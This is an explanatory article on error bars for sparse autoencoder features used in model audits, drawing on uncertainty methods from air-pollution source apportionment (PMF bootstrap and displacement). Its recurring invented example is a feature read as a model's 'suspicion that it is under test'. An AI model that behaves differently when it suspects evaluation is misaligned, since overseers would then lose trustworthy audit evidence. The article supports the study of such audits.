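# Quantifying uncertainty in feature decompositions used for model audits

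## What a feature decomposition claims and how it can be wrong

A feature decomposition approximates a neural network's activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions. In a language model, activations are the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A single number in that list seldom has a clear meaning by itself, so researchers decompose the whole list and then try to work out what each direction stands for. Auditors, who examine models for dangerous or deceptive tendencies, cite these directions as evidence of what happens inside a model, usually without error bars. Atmospheric scientists face a similar problem when they split measurements of polluted air into contributions from traffic, coal burning and other sources, and they have developed methods for calculating uncertainty intervals for those contributions.

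Suppose auditors run 1,000 prompts and report that "Feature 4,512 represents the model's suspicion that it is under test, and it fires on 3% of these prompts." The standard formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. This interval reflects only how much the 3% might vary if the auditors drew another 1,000 prompts from the same pool and changed nothing else. It doesn't account for the chance that a second decomposition of the same model would contain no such feature, that "suspicion" is the wrong name for it, or that the model would behave the same without it.

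### The two equations

The usual tool for decomposing a language model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set. Write $h$ for the activations at one token position. An SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It gives every feature a strength, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, the reconstruction. The columns together make up the dictionary. Training looks for the weights that minimise

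$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

averaged over a large body of text. The squared term measures how badly the reconstruction misses. The other term is the sum of the strengths, and it pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, with $\lambda$ setting how much accuracy to give up for that.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains a loophole in this loss. An SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing the output or increasing sparsity. To prevent this, training usually holds each decoder vector at length one. Newer designs replace the penalty on total strength. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest strengths and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of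 features above their thresholds.

The atmospheric counterpart is positive matrix factorization (PMF). Its input, as Norris, Duvall and colleagues (2014), in *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide*, describe it, is a matrix of air samples by chemical species, together with uncertainties for the measurements. The model is

$$x_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{p} g_{ik}f_{kj} + e_{ij}.$$

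Here $x_{ij}$ is the concentration of species $j$ in sample $i$. Each of the $p$ factors has a profile $f_k$, the mix of species that a source emits, and $g_{ik}$ is the amount that factor $k$ contributed to sample $i$. The residual $e_{ij}$ is whatever the factors fail to explain. The fit keeps $g$ and $f$ non-negative, or nearly so, and minimises

$$Q = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{e_{ij}}{u_{ij}}\right)^2,$$

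where $u_{ij}$ is the analyst's estimate of the measurement uncertainty. A miss on a poorly measured species thus costs less than an equal miss on a well-measured one.

Both models represent an observation as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by an amount. The pairing below is an inference from the form of the equations, not a published result.

| | PMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | Air sample | Token position |
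| What it consists of | Concentrations of chemical species | Activation dimensions |
| Pattern | Source profile | Decoder vector |
| Amount of the pattern | Source contribution | Feature strength |
| What remains | Residual | Reconstruction error |
| How the scale is fixed | Average contribution of each factor is one | Length of each decoder vector is one |

### Where the two fields differ

The most visible difference is size. In *Methods for estimating uncertainty in PMF solutions*, Brown, Eberly and colleagues (2015) fitted five to seven factors to 642 air samples from Sacramento, each measured for 19 chemical species. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. These SAEs have dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features, far more than the number of dimensions in the activations.

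In PMF, when there are fewer factors than species and no profile is a mixture of the others, the profiles determine a single best set of contributions for each sample. An SAE with more features than dimensions has infinitely many combinations of feature strengths that reconstruct the same activations exactly, so a sparsity constraint is needed to select one. The strength of feature 4,512 on a given prompt is therefore somewhat uncertain even if nobody disputes the dictionary. An SAE also lacks one of the constraints that limit the possible PMF solutions, because decoder vectors can contain negative numbers and source profiles cannot.

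PMF and SAEs also differ in measurement noise. Repeated measurements of the same air give different values, whereas a frozen language model run twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from rounding. An SAE's reconstruction error is therefore mostly structure that the dictionary failed to capture, and its loss has no measurement uncertainty $u_{ij}$ to divide by. This matters because PMF analysts use that uncertainty as the unit when deciding how much worse a fit may get before they reject it.

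PMF also has a basis in physics. Hopke (2021), in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, starts from the conservation of mass, which implies that the mass of particles on a filter is the sum of the masses from their sources. The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the conjecture that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

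A language model may have no single correct list of features, which would leave some intervals without a true value to contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) lean toward this view, regarding an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a list of what the model truly uses. An auditor can still ask how often a new SAE would contain a close match to feature 4,512, or how much the model's answers change without that feature. Both questions have definite answers whether or not a true dictionary exists.

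### Three causes of uncertainty

*Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions* (Paatero, Eberly and colleagues, 2014) traces the uncertainty of a positive matrix factorization (PMF) solution to random error, rotational ambiguity and modelling error. More data affects these three sources differently, so an auditor needs to know which of them a given interval includes.

Random error in PMF comes from the measurements and averages out as samples accumulate. In one of their simulations, the true amount of fine particles in a sea-salt factor was 0.10 micrograms per cubic metre. The interval ran from 0.00 to 0.69 with 50 samples and from 0.06 to 0.18 with 261, though part of this narrowing came from reduced rotational ambiguity. SAEs have no measurement noise, but they still have random error from the choice of text. The 2% to 4% interval around the invented finding reflects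 this error, and running more prompts would narrow it.

Rotational ambiguity means that different decompositions fit the same data equally or almost equally well. Suppose one plant emits only iron and another only sulphur, and every air sample contains the two in a ratio between 4:1 and 1:4. A pair of plants that emit iron and sulphur at 4:1 and at 1:4 would explain each sample just as well, and better instruments could not distinguish the two explanations. If the sulphur plant closes for a day, that day's sample contains only iron, and the second pair can reproduce it only with a negative contribution, which PMF forbids. Zeros like this rule out alternative decompositions. Larger data sets tend to contain more of them, so Paatero and colleagues expect rotational ambiguity to shrink as data grow. They also advise taking measurements in varied weather.

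SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, even though nearly all their strengths are zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2, a small language model, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, so more than 99% of strengths were zero. Even so, about 10% of features had a close match in at most 5% of the other runs. Together, these unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into features differently.

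To test whether shared regions could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of them to a single plane. New SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This looks like the SAE version of rotational ambiguity, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. Training can also stop at a slightly worse solution in one run than in another, and comparing seeds does not distinguish this from a tie between equally good solutions.

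More training data helps, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. They also proved that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge on the same features if both have the same objective, the loss on the data approaches the loss on the whole population, training finds the best solution, and there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. More tokens don't help meet the last condition, which amounts to the absence of rotational ambiguity. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off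 near 8%, even at 10 billion tokens.

Modelling error arises when the assumed form of the decomposition is wrong. In air data, a source's profile may change as the plume reacts on its way to the monitor, or the analyst may have picked the wrong number of factors. More samples do not average such errors away, though a large data set may support a richer model that removes some of them. In SAEs, the penalty on total strength makes features read too low even when they are clearly present. Another SAE error is absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. If a feature for "multiple-choice exam" had absorbed part of feature 4,512, the 3% would be too low by the same amount whether it was measured on a thousand prompts or a million.

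Paatero and colleagues infer that modelling error matters most, relative to other causes of uncertainty, in the largest data sets. SAE training commonly uses hundreds of millions of tokens or more. If the inference carries over to SAEs, the sampling interval that an auditor can compute in a minute covers the smallest share of the uncertainty. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that better reconstruction and sparsity do not establish that an SAE has learned the dictionary that generated the data, so a low loss does not rule out modelling error.

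### Coverage and calibration

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is a measure of whether a method's stated confidence can be trusted. Suppose a simulation uses 200 known values and a method puts a 90% interval around its estimate of each. If 180 of the intervals contain the true value, coverage is 90%, which matches the stated confidence, so the intervals are calibrated. If only 130 do, coverage is 65% and the method is overconfident. Probabilities can be tested the same way. If an auditor rates each of 50 feature labels as 80% likely to be correct, about 40 should be correct if the ratings are calibrated. Coverage needs to be read together with width, because an interval from 0% to 100% around a firing rate always contains the true rate but gives no information about it.

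Even established methods can understate uncertainty. Paatero and colleagues tested their methods for estimating it on synthetic air data with four sources and 16 chemical species. One method was the bootstrap, which refits the model to data sets drawn with replacement from the original. Intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the bootstrap results, which a reader would naturally read as 90% intervals, contained between 56% and 81% of the true values, depending on the data set. The other methods generally did better, but on one data set of 50 samples, all three methods gave intervals for the copper content of the copper factor that fell below the true value of 0.0025 micrograms per cubic metre. The highest upper limit was 0.0023.

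### Four things an interval can describe

The sentence about feature 4,512 combines claims about a direction, a strength, a label and an effect on behaviour. Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right.

A feature's direction is its decoder vector, and another training run may not produce the same one. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. An auditor who picked a feature at random from that dictionary would probably be describing one that a second run would lack.

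The strength is how much of the feature is present on a given input, and the 3% figure summarizes strengths. In the atmospheric work, Paatero and colleagues derived intervals for source profiles and, by extension, for each factor's average contribution, but not for contributions to particular samples. They found no straightforward way to derive those, and were unsure how to combine the rotational and random parts of the uncertainty. The quantities they list as lacking intervals include the largest 10% of contributions and the weekday-to-weekend ratio. A count of prompts on which a feature fires is the same kind of quantity, so their methods don't provide an interval for it either.

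A label is a human or automated interpretation of the direction, and it can be wrong. PMF analysts face the same problem when they name a factor "diesel vehicles" because it is rich in elemental carbon. If the uncertainty interval for elemental carbon extends down to zero, the name is in doubt, so Paatero and colleagues recommend referring to the uncertainty in "factor F1" rather than in the diesel factor.

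An SAE feature's label can score well even when the feature's direction is unreliable. One feature in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". A language model given only that label predicted where the feature fired with 86.5% accuracy, yet the feature's counterpart in a second SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and some features still earned high scores for their labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) observes that work on automatic labelling has concentrated on the quality of explanations rather than on statistical validation.

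The effect on behaviour is the change in the model's output when someone removes or amplifies the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features from GPT-2's activations, taking four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones fire less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the model's predictions far more. These results are averages over many features, so an auditor cannot learn from them what feature 4,512 does. The auditor has to experiment on that feature, measure the difference in outputs, and use ordinary statistics to put an interval on it. The interval is for the effect of removing that feature's direction, so it would stay the same even if the label "suspicion" were wrong.

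## How source apportionment puts intervals on its factors

Source apportionment estimates how much each pollution source adds to the air at a monitor. Many practitioners use EPA PMF 5.0, a free program that the US Environmental Protection Agency released in 2014. The program can put an interval on each number in a source profile by three methods. The bootstrap refits the model to resampled data. Displacement pushes one number away from its fitted value until the fit becomes noticeably worse, and the combined method applies displacement to every resampled data set.

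All of the methods start from a single fitted solution, the base case. PMF begins with random values and adjusts them until Q, the measure of misfit, stops falling. It may stop at a local minimum, where every small change worsens the fit even though a very different solution would fit better. Analysts therefore repeat the fit from about 20 random starts and keep the solution with the lowest Q. They have also chosen the number of factors by this point, and none of the methods varies it.

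### The bootstrap

To build a resampled data set, the program randomly draws blocks of consecutive samples, with replacement, until the new set has as many samples as the original. Some samples appear several times and others not at all. Drawing blocks instead of single days preserves the similarity between one day's air and the next day's. The program then fits PMF to the new data.

A factor's position in the list is arbitrary, so factor 3 in the new fit may correspond to factor 5 in the base case. The program matches factors by their contributions. For each pair it takes the new factor's contributions, $u$, and the base factor's contributions to the same samples, $v$, and calculates their uncentred correlation:

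$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\sqrt{(u \cdot u)(v \cdot v)}}.$$

The more familiar Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each series first, which makes it misleading when a source emits steadily. Suppose a factor contributes 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98 to three samples in the base case, and 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 in the new fit. The two series are almost identical, but their Pearson correlation is −0.5 because only noise remains after the subtraction. Their uncentred correlation is above 0.999.

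SAE researchers use the same formula, which they call cosine similarity, to compare decoder vectors. PMF applies it to amounts rather than patterns, so the closest SAE equivalent would be matching features by how strongly they fire on the same tokens. This comparison is an inference from the formulas.

Each new factor maps to the base factor it correlates with most, if the correlation exceeds a threshold. Paatero et al. and Brown et al. both set the threshold at 0.8, though the program's default is 0.6. A factor that doesn't reach it stays unmapped, and two new factors can map to the same base factor. Norris et al. recommend 100 resamples for a final result. The interval for each element of a profile runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile across the resamples.

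The program also reports the share of resamples in which each base factor had a match. If the share is around 80% or less, Norris and colleagues advise analysts to investigate the factor's main species and run the other two methods. The share is similar to the reappearance rate for SAE features, except that here the data change from one fit to the next. Analysts need to report it with the interval, because an interval built only from matched factors leaves out the resamples in which the factor did not appear. Paatero and colleagues counted only matched factors in their coverage tests, and in one simulated data set a sea-salt factor had a match in just 67% of resamples.

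The bootstrap depends little on the analyst's estimates of measurement uncertainty. Doubling all of them leaves the intervals unchanged, unless it alters how the program treats outliers. However, the bootstrap captures only part of the rotational ambiguity, and it is sensitive to the zeros that limit this ambiguity. In one simulated data set of 50 samples, the soil factor's contribution was zero in only one sample. A resample of 50 individual samples misses that one with probability $(49/50)^{50}$, or about 36%, and solutions that the zero had ruled out may then become possible and widen the interval. Paatero and colleagues consider the wider interval correct if the zero was a fluke, and too wide if it was reliable.

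### Displacement

Displacement tests one element of one profile at a time. Let $f_{kj}$ be the amount of species $j$ in the profile of factor $k$. The program fixes this element at some value $d$, refits everything else, and calculates how much the misfit has grown:

$$dQ(f_{kj}=d) = Q(f_{kj}=d) - Q_{\text{opt}},$$

where $Q_{\text{opt}}$ is the misfit of the base case. It raises $d$ until $dQ$ reaches a preset limit, $dQ_{\max}$, and then lowers $d$ from the fitted value in the same way. The two end points form the interval. If the element reaches zero before $dQ$ reaches the limit, the interval ends at zero. A solution with seven factors and 20 species has 140 such intervals.

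Because the rest of the solution can adjust, the interval includes rotational ambiguity. For example, the program might force extra iron into a traffic profile. If iron in the soil factor can decrease and the contributions can shift to compensate, Q hardly rises and $d$ can become large. If zeros elsewhere in the solution prevent this compensation, Q rises quickly and the interval is short.

The usual limits are 4, 8, 16 and 32, although Paatero and colleagues used 4, 8, 15 and 25 in their simulations. The first limit comes from an analogy with ordinary least squares. In a linear model with known, independent errors, moving one parameter two standard errors from its best value raises Q by exactly $2^2 = 4$. If the errors are also normally distributed, an interval of plus or minus two standard errors has a confidence of about 95%. PMF is not linear, so Paatero and colleagues treat the interval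 at $dQ_{\max}=4$ as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

Comparing the intervals at different limits also helps show where the uncertainty comes from. Without rotational ambiguity, the width should grow with the square root of the limit, so going from 4 to 16 should double it. If rotational ambiguity dominates, the width should hardly change, because moving $d$ barely raises Q until some other element reaches zero, and then Q rises steeply.

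Outliers complicate the calculation because the program gives them less weight as it fits, and each change of weights alters Q even if the fit stays the same. The program therefore moves $d$ in small steps, measures the slope of Q at each one, and adds up the slopes to estimate $dQ$.

Each interval applies to one element at a time. If an analyst took the upper limit for every species in a factor, the resulting profile might not be a possible solution. Chemists had earlier developed a way to find the two complete solutions in which a given factor accounts for the most and the least of the data. Paatero and colleagues expect their intervals to be wider than the range between those solutions, and regard the two methods as solving different mathematical problems.

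The developers' accounts differ on whether displacement includes random error. Norris and colleagues state in the user guide that it does not, while Paatero and colleagues and Brown and colleagues state that it does. The second view is more consistent with the formula, because $Q$ divides each residual by its measurement uncertainty. Noisier data therefore allow a larger displacement before $dQ$ reaches 4.

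### Factor swaps and falls in Q

A displacement run can also show that a solution is too poorly determined for any interval to be useful. Sometimes the program can gradually turn a traffic factor into a soil factor, and the soil factor into the traffic factor, while Q stays within the limit. Paatero and colleagues call this a factor swap. The final solution is harmless because only the order of the factors has changed, but every mixture of traffic and soil along the way also fits acceptably, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them.

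The program can detect swaps by calculating the uncentred correlation between each displaced factor and each original factor. After a swap, a displaced factor correlates weakly with its own original and almost perfectly with another factor's original. Norris and colleagues advise against interpreting a solution that has swaps at $dQ_{\max}=4$. Analysts can try fewer factors, or exclude marginal species or unusual events. If swaps involve only two of seven factors, the other five may still be informative, but Paatero and colleagues call their conclusions about swaps preliminary because there was little practical experience with swaps.

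The other warning sign is a fall in Q. The base case should have the lowest possible misfit, so forcing an element away from its fitted value should only make the fit worse. If Q falls instead, the base case was only a local minimum, and the intervals are invalid because they surround the wrong solution. Norris and colleagues suggest 40 random starts if Q changes by more than 0.5%. Above 1%, they advise analysts not to publish displacement results until they have found the true minimum and rerun the method.

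### Displacing every resample

The combined method refits the model to a bootstrap resample, then displaces elements of the new solution and records the lowest and highest value each element reaches. It repeats this for every resample. Each element's interval runs from the 5th percentile of its lowest values to the 95th percentile of its highest values.

Paatero and colleagues describe a region of acceptable solutions. Each resample puts the fit at a random point in that region, and displacement then explores the area around that point. Since resampling already accounts for much of the variation, the displacements can be weaker, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. This makes the combined intervals less sensitive to errors in the stated measurement uncertainties than intervals from displacement alone.

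To save time, analysts usually displace only the species that identify a source, such as silicon and calcium for soil. The other species still change as the model refits, and the program records their extremes too. The resulting intervals can be too short, so any species essential to naming a factor should always be displaced.

The program discards any resample that produces swaps or a large fall in Q. In the simulated data set where the sea-salt factor often disappeared, it discarded 12 of 50. Paatero and colleagues still judged the remaining intervals reliable, but they had no rule for how many discards would be too many.

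### Why Fpeak gives only a lower limit

Before these methods existed, analysts often explored rotational ambiguity with a setting called Fpeak. In this field, a rotation is any change to the profiles and contributions that leaves their product the same. A positive Fpeak pushes the fit towards profiles with more values near zero and contributions with fewer values near zero, and a negative Fpeak does the opposite. Analysts ran the fit at several Fpeak values and treated the spread of results as the rotational uncertainty.

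Fpeak is a single number, but a solution can rotate in many ways at once. In *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models*, Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002) counted $p^2-p$ elementary rotations for $p$ factors, each of which changes one factor's contributions and another's profile. There are 12 for four factors and 90 for ten. Changing Fpeak traces only one path through the space of possible rotations. The solutions on that path are alternatives to one another, so the uncertainty is at least as large as their spread, but solutions off the path may differ far more. They also showed that no value of Fpeak is best unless the analyst has outside knowledge of where the zeros should be.

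Displacement avoids this limitation by moving each element as far as the fit allows. Norris and colleagues warn against running it on a solution that Fpeak has already altered. Fpeak moves more values towards zero, which shortens the intervals and can mislead the analyst.

### Tests on simulated air

Paatero and colleagues built their simulated data from four factors found in an earlier analysis of air in Phoenix, Arizona, and treated those factors as the true ones. Coal combustion supplied 49% of the total, soil 40%, copper smelting 9% and aged sea salt 2%. One of the 16 species was PM2.5, the total mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres.

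They produced the data by multiplying profiles by contributions and adding random errors. In the version with small errors, the standard deviation of every error was 5% of the true value. In the realistic version, it ranged from 5% for sulphur to 125% for nickel. They gave PMF the exact uncertainties they had used to generate the errors, and fitted the correct number of factors. Each data set had 50 or 261 samples.

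With realistic errors, the methods gave these intervals for the PM2.5 in the coal factor, in micrograms per cubic metre. The true value was 2.24.

| Method | 50 samples | 261 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 1.52 to 2.38 | 1.98 to 2.27 |
| Displacement | 2.08 to 2.49 | 2.08 to 2.36 |
| Combined | 1.54 to 2.64 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

All six intervals contain the true value. With 50 samples, the bootstrap interval is about twice as wide as the displacement interval. Paatero and colleagues attribute this difference to resamples that leave out some of the few zeros. With 261 samples, the two intervals are almost equally wide.

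A single factor gives little evidence about reliability, so they also calculated coverage over all 64 profile elements. They made two data sets of each kind, and the table gives the coverage for both.

| Simulated data | Bootstrap | Displacement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples, small errors | 77%, 73% | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 50 samples, realistic errors | 78%, 81% | 95%, 100% | 97%, 98% |
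| 261 samples, small errors | 75%, 56% | 95%, 94% | 98%, 97% |
| 261 samples, realistic errors | 75%, 59% | 92%, 89% | 91%, 83% |

They repeated the calculation without the sea-salt factor, which some resamples had failed to reproduce. With those results included, the bootstrap's coverage still ranges from 56% to 81%. Coverage ranges from 85% to 100% for displacement and from 77% to 100% for the combined method.

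Narrow intervals do not fully explain the bootstrap's overconfidence. In the first data set with 50 samples and small errors, the median bootstrap interval was slightly wider relative to its midpoint than the median displacement interval (0.91 against 0.82), yet bootstrap coverage was 21 percentage points lower. Many of the bootstrap intervals were probably centred too far from the truth. Paatero and colleagues could not explain why the bootstrap's coverage differed so much between the two larger data sets with small errors.

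Displacement did better, but these results do not show that it is calibrated. Paatero and colleagues give its intervals no confidence level and say only that they contain the truth with a high but often unknown probability. Treated as 95% intervals, by analogy with least squares, they contained the truth too often in some tests and too rarely in others.

Coverage tended to fall as the data sets grew, which surprised Paatero and colleagues. They tentatively suggest that small data sets have few zeros and therefore some extremely long intervals, which contain the true value almost regardless of how good the method is. If so, part of the high coverage at 50 samples comes from intervals too long to be informative.

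The tests also favoured the methods. PMF was given the exact measurement uncertainties, and the data really were sums of four fixed profiles. Paatero and colleagues reported displacement coverage only where no factors swapped and Q fell by less than 0.5, and they excluded resamples with swaps from the combined results. The figures therefore apply to solutions that had passed the diagnostic checks.

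### One factor too many

In a separate test, Paatero and colleagues used PMF to fit five factors to data from the same four sources, with slightly wrong measurement uncertainties as input. With 50 samples, the fit produced recognisable soil, salt, copper and coal factors, plus a fifth made of small amounts of several species. The fifth factor had a match in only 20% of bootstrap resamples, while the other four had one in every resample.

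Displacement showed stronger signs of a problem. The fifth factor swapped repeatedly, and all the genuine factors except copper swapped even at the smallest limit. Q also fell by 2.6, or about 0.8% of its total. When Paatero and colleagues fitted four factors to the same data, the swaps disappeared, which suggests that the extra factor caused them rather than the wrong uncertainties.

With 261 samples, the fit split coal into two factors instead. The bootstrap matched both coal factors in 80% of resamples, which is borderline under the guide's rule, so an analyst who used only the bootstrap might have accepted them. Displacement produced many swaps between the two coal factors and none among soil, copper and salt. It also lowered Q by 28, or about 1.6%, which is enough to rule out publishing the intervals.

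SAE researchers also see one feature split into several when they enlarge a dictionary. Testing whether two features can trade places might reveal some splits that repeated training misses. This is an inference from the simulated coal factor, and Paatero and colleagues tested only one extra factor in a very small model.

### The developers' cautions

Paatero and colleagues do not believe that theory can supply the right value of $dQ_{\max}$ for real data. If the model were exactly right, a rise in Q of about 20 might be too much for any number of samples. With modelling error, Q probably varies in proportion to the amount of data, so a percentage would make more sense. They suggest that 1% could be right for some data sets and 5% or 0.5% for others. An analyst could check a value by dividing a real data set into parts, fitting each one, and seeing whether the profiles differ by more than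 their displacement intervals imply.

Displacement also depends on the stated measurement uncertainties. If an analyst halves all of them, Q becomes four times as large, so $dQ$ reaches 4 after about half the displacement and the intervals are about half as long, although the data are the same. Uncertainties that are too large make the intervals too long. For this reason, EPA PMF doesn't displace species that the analyst has marked as weak, a label that triples their uncertainty. Errors correlated across species or samples also make displacement intervals too short.

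Modelling error is the largest gap, and Paatero and colleagues had no quantitative results for data where it is large. An extra factor produced clear warnings in the simulations, but they did not know whether the warnings would be as clear if several things were wrong at once. They say that replacing many measurements below the detection limit, for example, might invalidate all three methods.

They advise repeating the simulations, using realistic patterns with known answers, whenever someone applies the methods to a new kind of data. Language-model activations are a new kind of data, so auditors cannot apply the coverage figures for simulated air to SAEs.

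### What the methods cost

Paatero and colleagues estimated the computation needed for a large air data set with 30 species and 10 factors, and therefore 300 profile elements. They measured it in units of one PMF fit from a random start.

| Task | Approximate cost in fits |
|---|---|
| Finding the base case | 20 |
| Bootstrap with 50 resamples | 50 |
| Displacing all 300 elements | 3,000 |
| Combined method, 50 resamples, all 300 elements | 150,000 |
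| Combined method, 50 resamples, 10 elements | 5,000 |

They assumed that displacing one element takes as much computation as 10 fits. It may take only as much as a few fits if the solution is well determined, and as much as several tens if factors rotate or swap. Displacement took Brown and colleagues from under an hour to nine hours on a desktop computer, depending on the data set. Sapper, Youn and colleagues have since developed a way to do the fitting itself with much less computation, described in *Positive matrix factorization of large real-time atmospheric mass spectrometry datasets* (2025).

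Each fit of an SAE is a full training run. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 would be enough for a bootstrap, but a dictionary of 16,384 features has millions of elements, too many to displace one by one. Auditors would have to choose a few elements or directions that matter for a particular finding, much as PMF analysts do in the combined method.

### What has changed by 2026

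The software's three methods remain the standard routine, although EPA plans no further updates to PMF 5.0 and no longer offers technical support, according to its web page *Positive Matrix Factorization Model for Environmental Data Analyses*, last updated in March 2025. On the same page, EPA discloses a flaw in the bootstrap. The program suggests a block length using a 2004 algorithm, without the correction that the algorithm's developers made in 2009. Analysts can calculate a better length elsewhere and enter it by hand.

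*ESAT*, by Smith, Cyterski and colleagues (2024), presents an open-source successor, the Environmental Source Apportionment Toolkit. The toolkit replicates the bootstrap, displacement and combined methods, according to *Alpha Release of the US Environmental Protection Agency’s Environmental Source Apportionment Toolkit*, by Hopke, Smith and colleagues (2025). It also adds a synthetic data generator, which makes the recommended simulations easier, and a test of how the solution responds to small changes in the measurement uncertainties. Hopke and colleagues planned a full release for late 2025. According to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, the code had not changed between 14 November 2025 and early November 2026.

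By default, the new program, ESAT, starts each bootstrap fit from the base case's profiles and reuses the base case's random seed, according to its documentation. This probably makes factors easier to match, but it also makes a refit less likely to reach a very different solution. The intervals may therefore understate the variation that fresh random starts would reveal. An auditor who bootstraps an SAE by continuing to train the original one would face the same problem.

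Analysts still use the old program, EPA PMF 5.0. Dinh, Uzu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Toolbox for accurate estimation and validation of PMF solutions* and listed bootstrap and displacement results among the usual criteria for judging a solution. They also cite an exercise in which 38 research groups analysed the same data and reported widely different numbers of sources. All three methods keep the number of factors fixed, so no group's intervals would have reflected the disagreement over the number of sources.

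Newer work has begun to address the lack of intervals for contributions to individual samples. In *PMF-resolved source contribution uncertainty estimation via effective variance least squares*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a standard deviation for each contribution from the fitted profiles and the measured concentrations. They tried this on 837 daily samples from Tianjin, China. In an SAE, the corresponding quantity would be the uncertainty in a feature's strength on one token.

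Other researchers have used alternatives to the three methods. *Bayesian Source Apportionment of Spatio-temporal air pollution data* (2025) reviews models that start with a probability distribution over possible profiles or contributions and update it with the data, and describes them as a more principled and comprehensive treatment of uncertainty. Jin, Salmerón and colleagues (2025), in *Use of multi-pollutant air sensor data and geometric non-negative matrix factorization*, chose a different quantity to estimate. ESAT could not process their 451,946 one-minute records from a Baltimore neighbourhood on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and other least-squares software gave results that changed when the data were rescaled or a few observations were removed.

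Instead of putting intervals on the profiles, Jin and colleagues estimated the share of each pollutant that comes from each source. In PMF notation, with $\bar g_k$ as the average contribution of source $k$, the share for pollutant $j$ is

$$\phi_{kj} = \frac{\bar g_k f_{kj}}{\sum_{l}\bar g_l f_{lj}}.$$

Rescaling a profile and its contributions in opposite directions leaves this share unchanged, as does measuring a pollutant in different units. *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment* (2025) provides an estimator that approaches the true shares as data accumulate, even when the separate profiles and contributions are not unique. The estimator requires each source to dominate the mixture occasionally, which is a weaker condition than requiring the other sources to be completely absent. Jin and colleagues used 100 bootstrap resamples to measure the uncertainty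 in the shares. If the condition holds, rotational ambiguity doesn't affect the shares, so they don't need displacement to measure that ambiguity.

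## Choosing how many features to fit

PMF's intervals all depend on the number of factors. No formula gives that number, so analysts try several values and compare the solutions. People who train SAEs have to choose both the dictionary size and how many features can be active at once.

### Six factors in Sacramento

Adding a factor lowers Q even when the factor is spurious, because the model has more numbers to adjust. Brown and colleagues therefore compared Q with the value it should have if the model and the stated measurement uncertainties are both right:

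$$Q_{\text{expected}} = nm - p(n+m).$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $m$ the number of species and $p$ the number of factors. The first term is the number of measurements, and the second is the number of contributions and profile elements that the model fits. The Sacramento data have 642 × 19 = 12,198 measurements. A model with five factors fits 3,305 numbers, which leaves 8,893, and each further factor adds another 661 fitted numbers. If Q divided by Q-expected is near 1, the residuals are about as large as the stated uncertainties.

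| | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-expected | 8,893 | 8,232 | 7,571 |
| Q/Q-expected | 5.5 | 4.93 | 4.63 |
| Factors that some bootstrap resamples did not match | Chlorine (86% matched) | Copper (94%) | Sodium (72%), copper (80%) |
| Swaps under displacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined-method cases with swaps | 0% | 0% | 28% |

All three ratios are far above 1, so residuals were typically more than twice the stated uncertainty. Brown and colleagues concluded that the uncertainties were inaccurate, that the sources' profiles had changed during more than five years of sampling, or both. They couldn't use the size of the ratio to choose a solution, so they looked at how much it fell as factors were added. It fell by 0.57 with the sixth factor and by 0.30 with the seventh. (The Q values in their table actually give a ratio of 4.70 for seven factors, which would make the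 second drop even smaller.) A small drop can mean that the newest factor is unnecessary.

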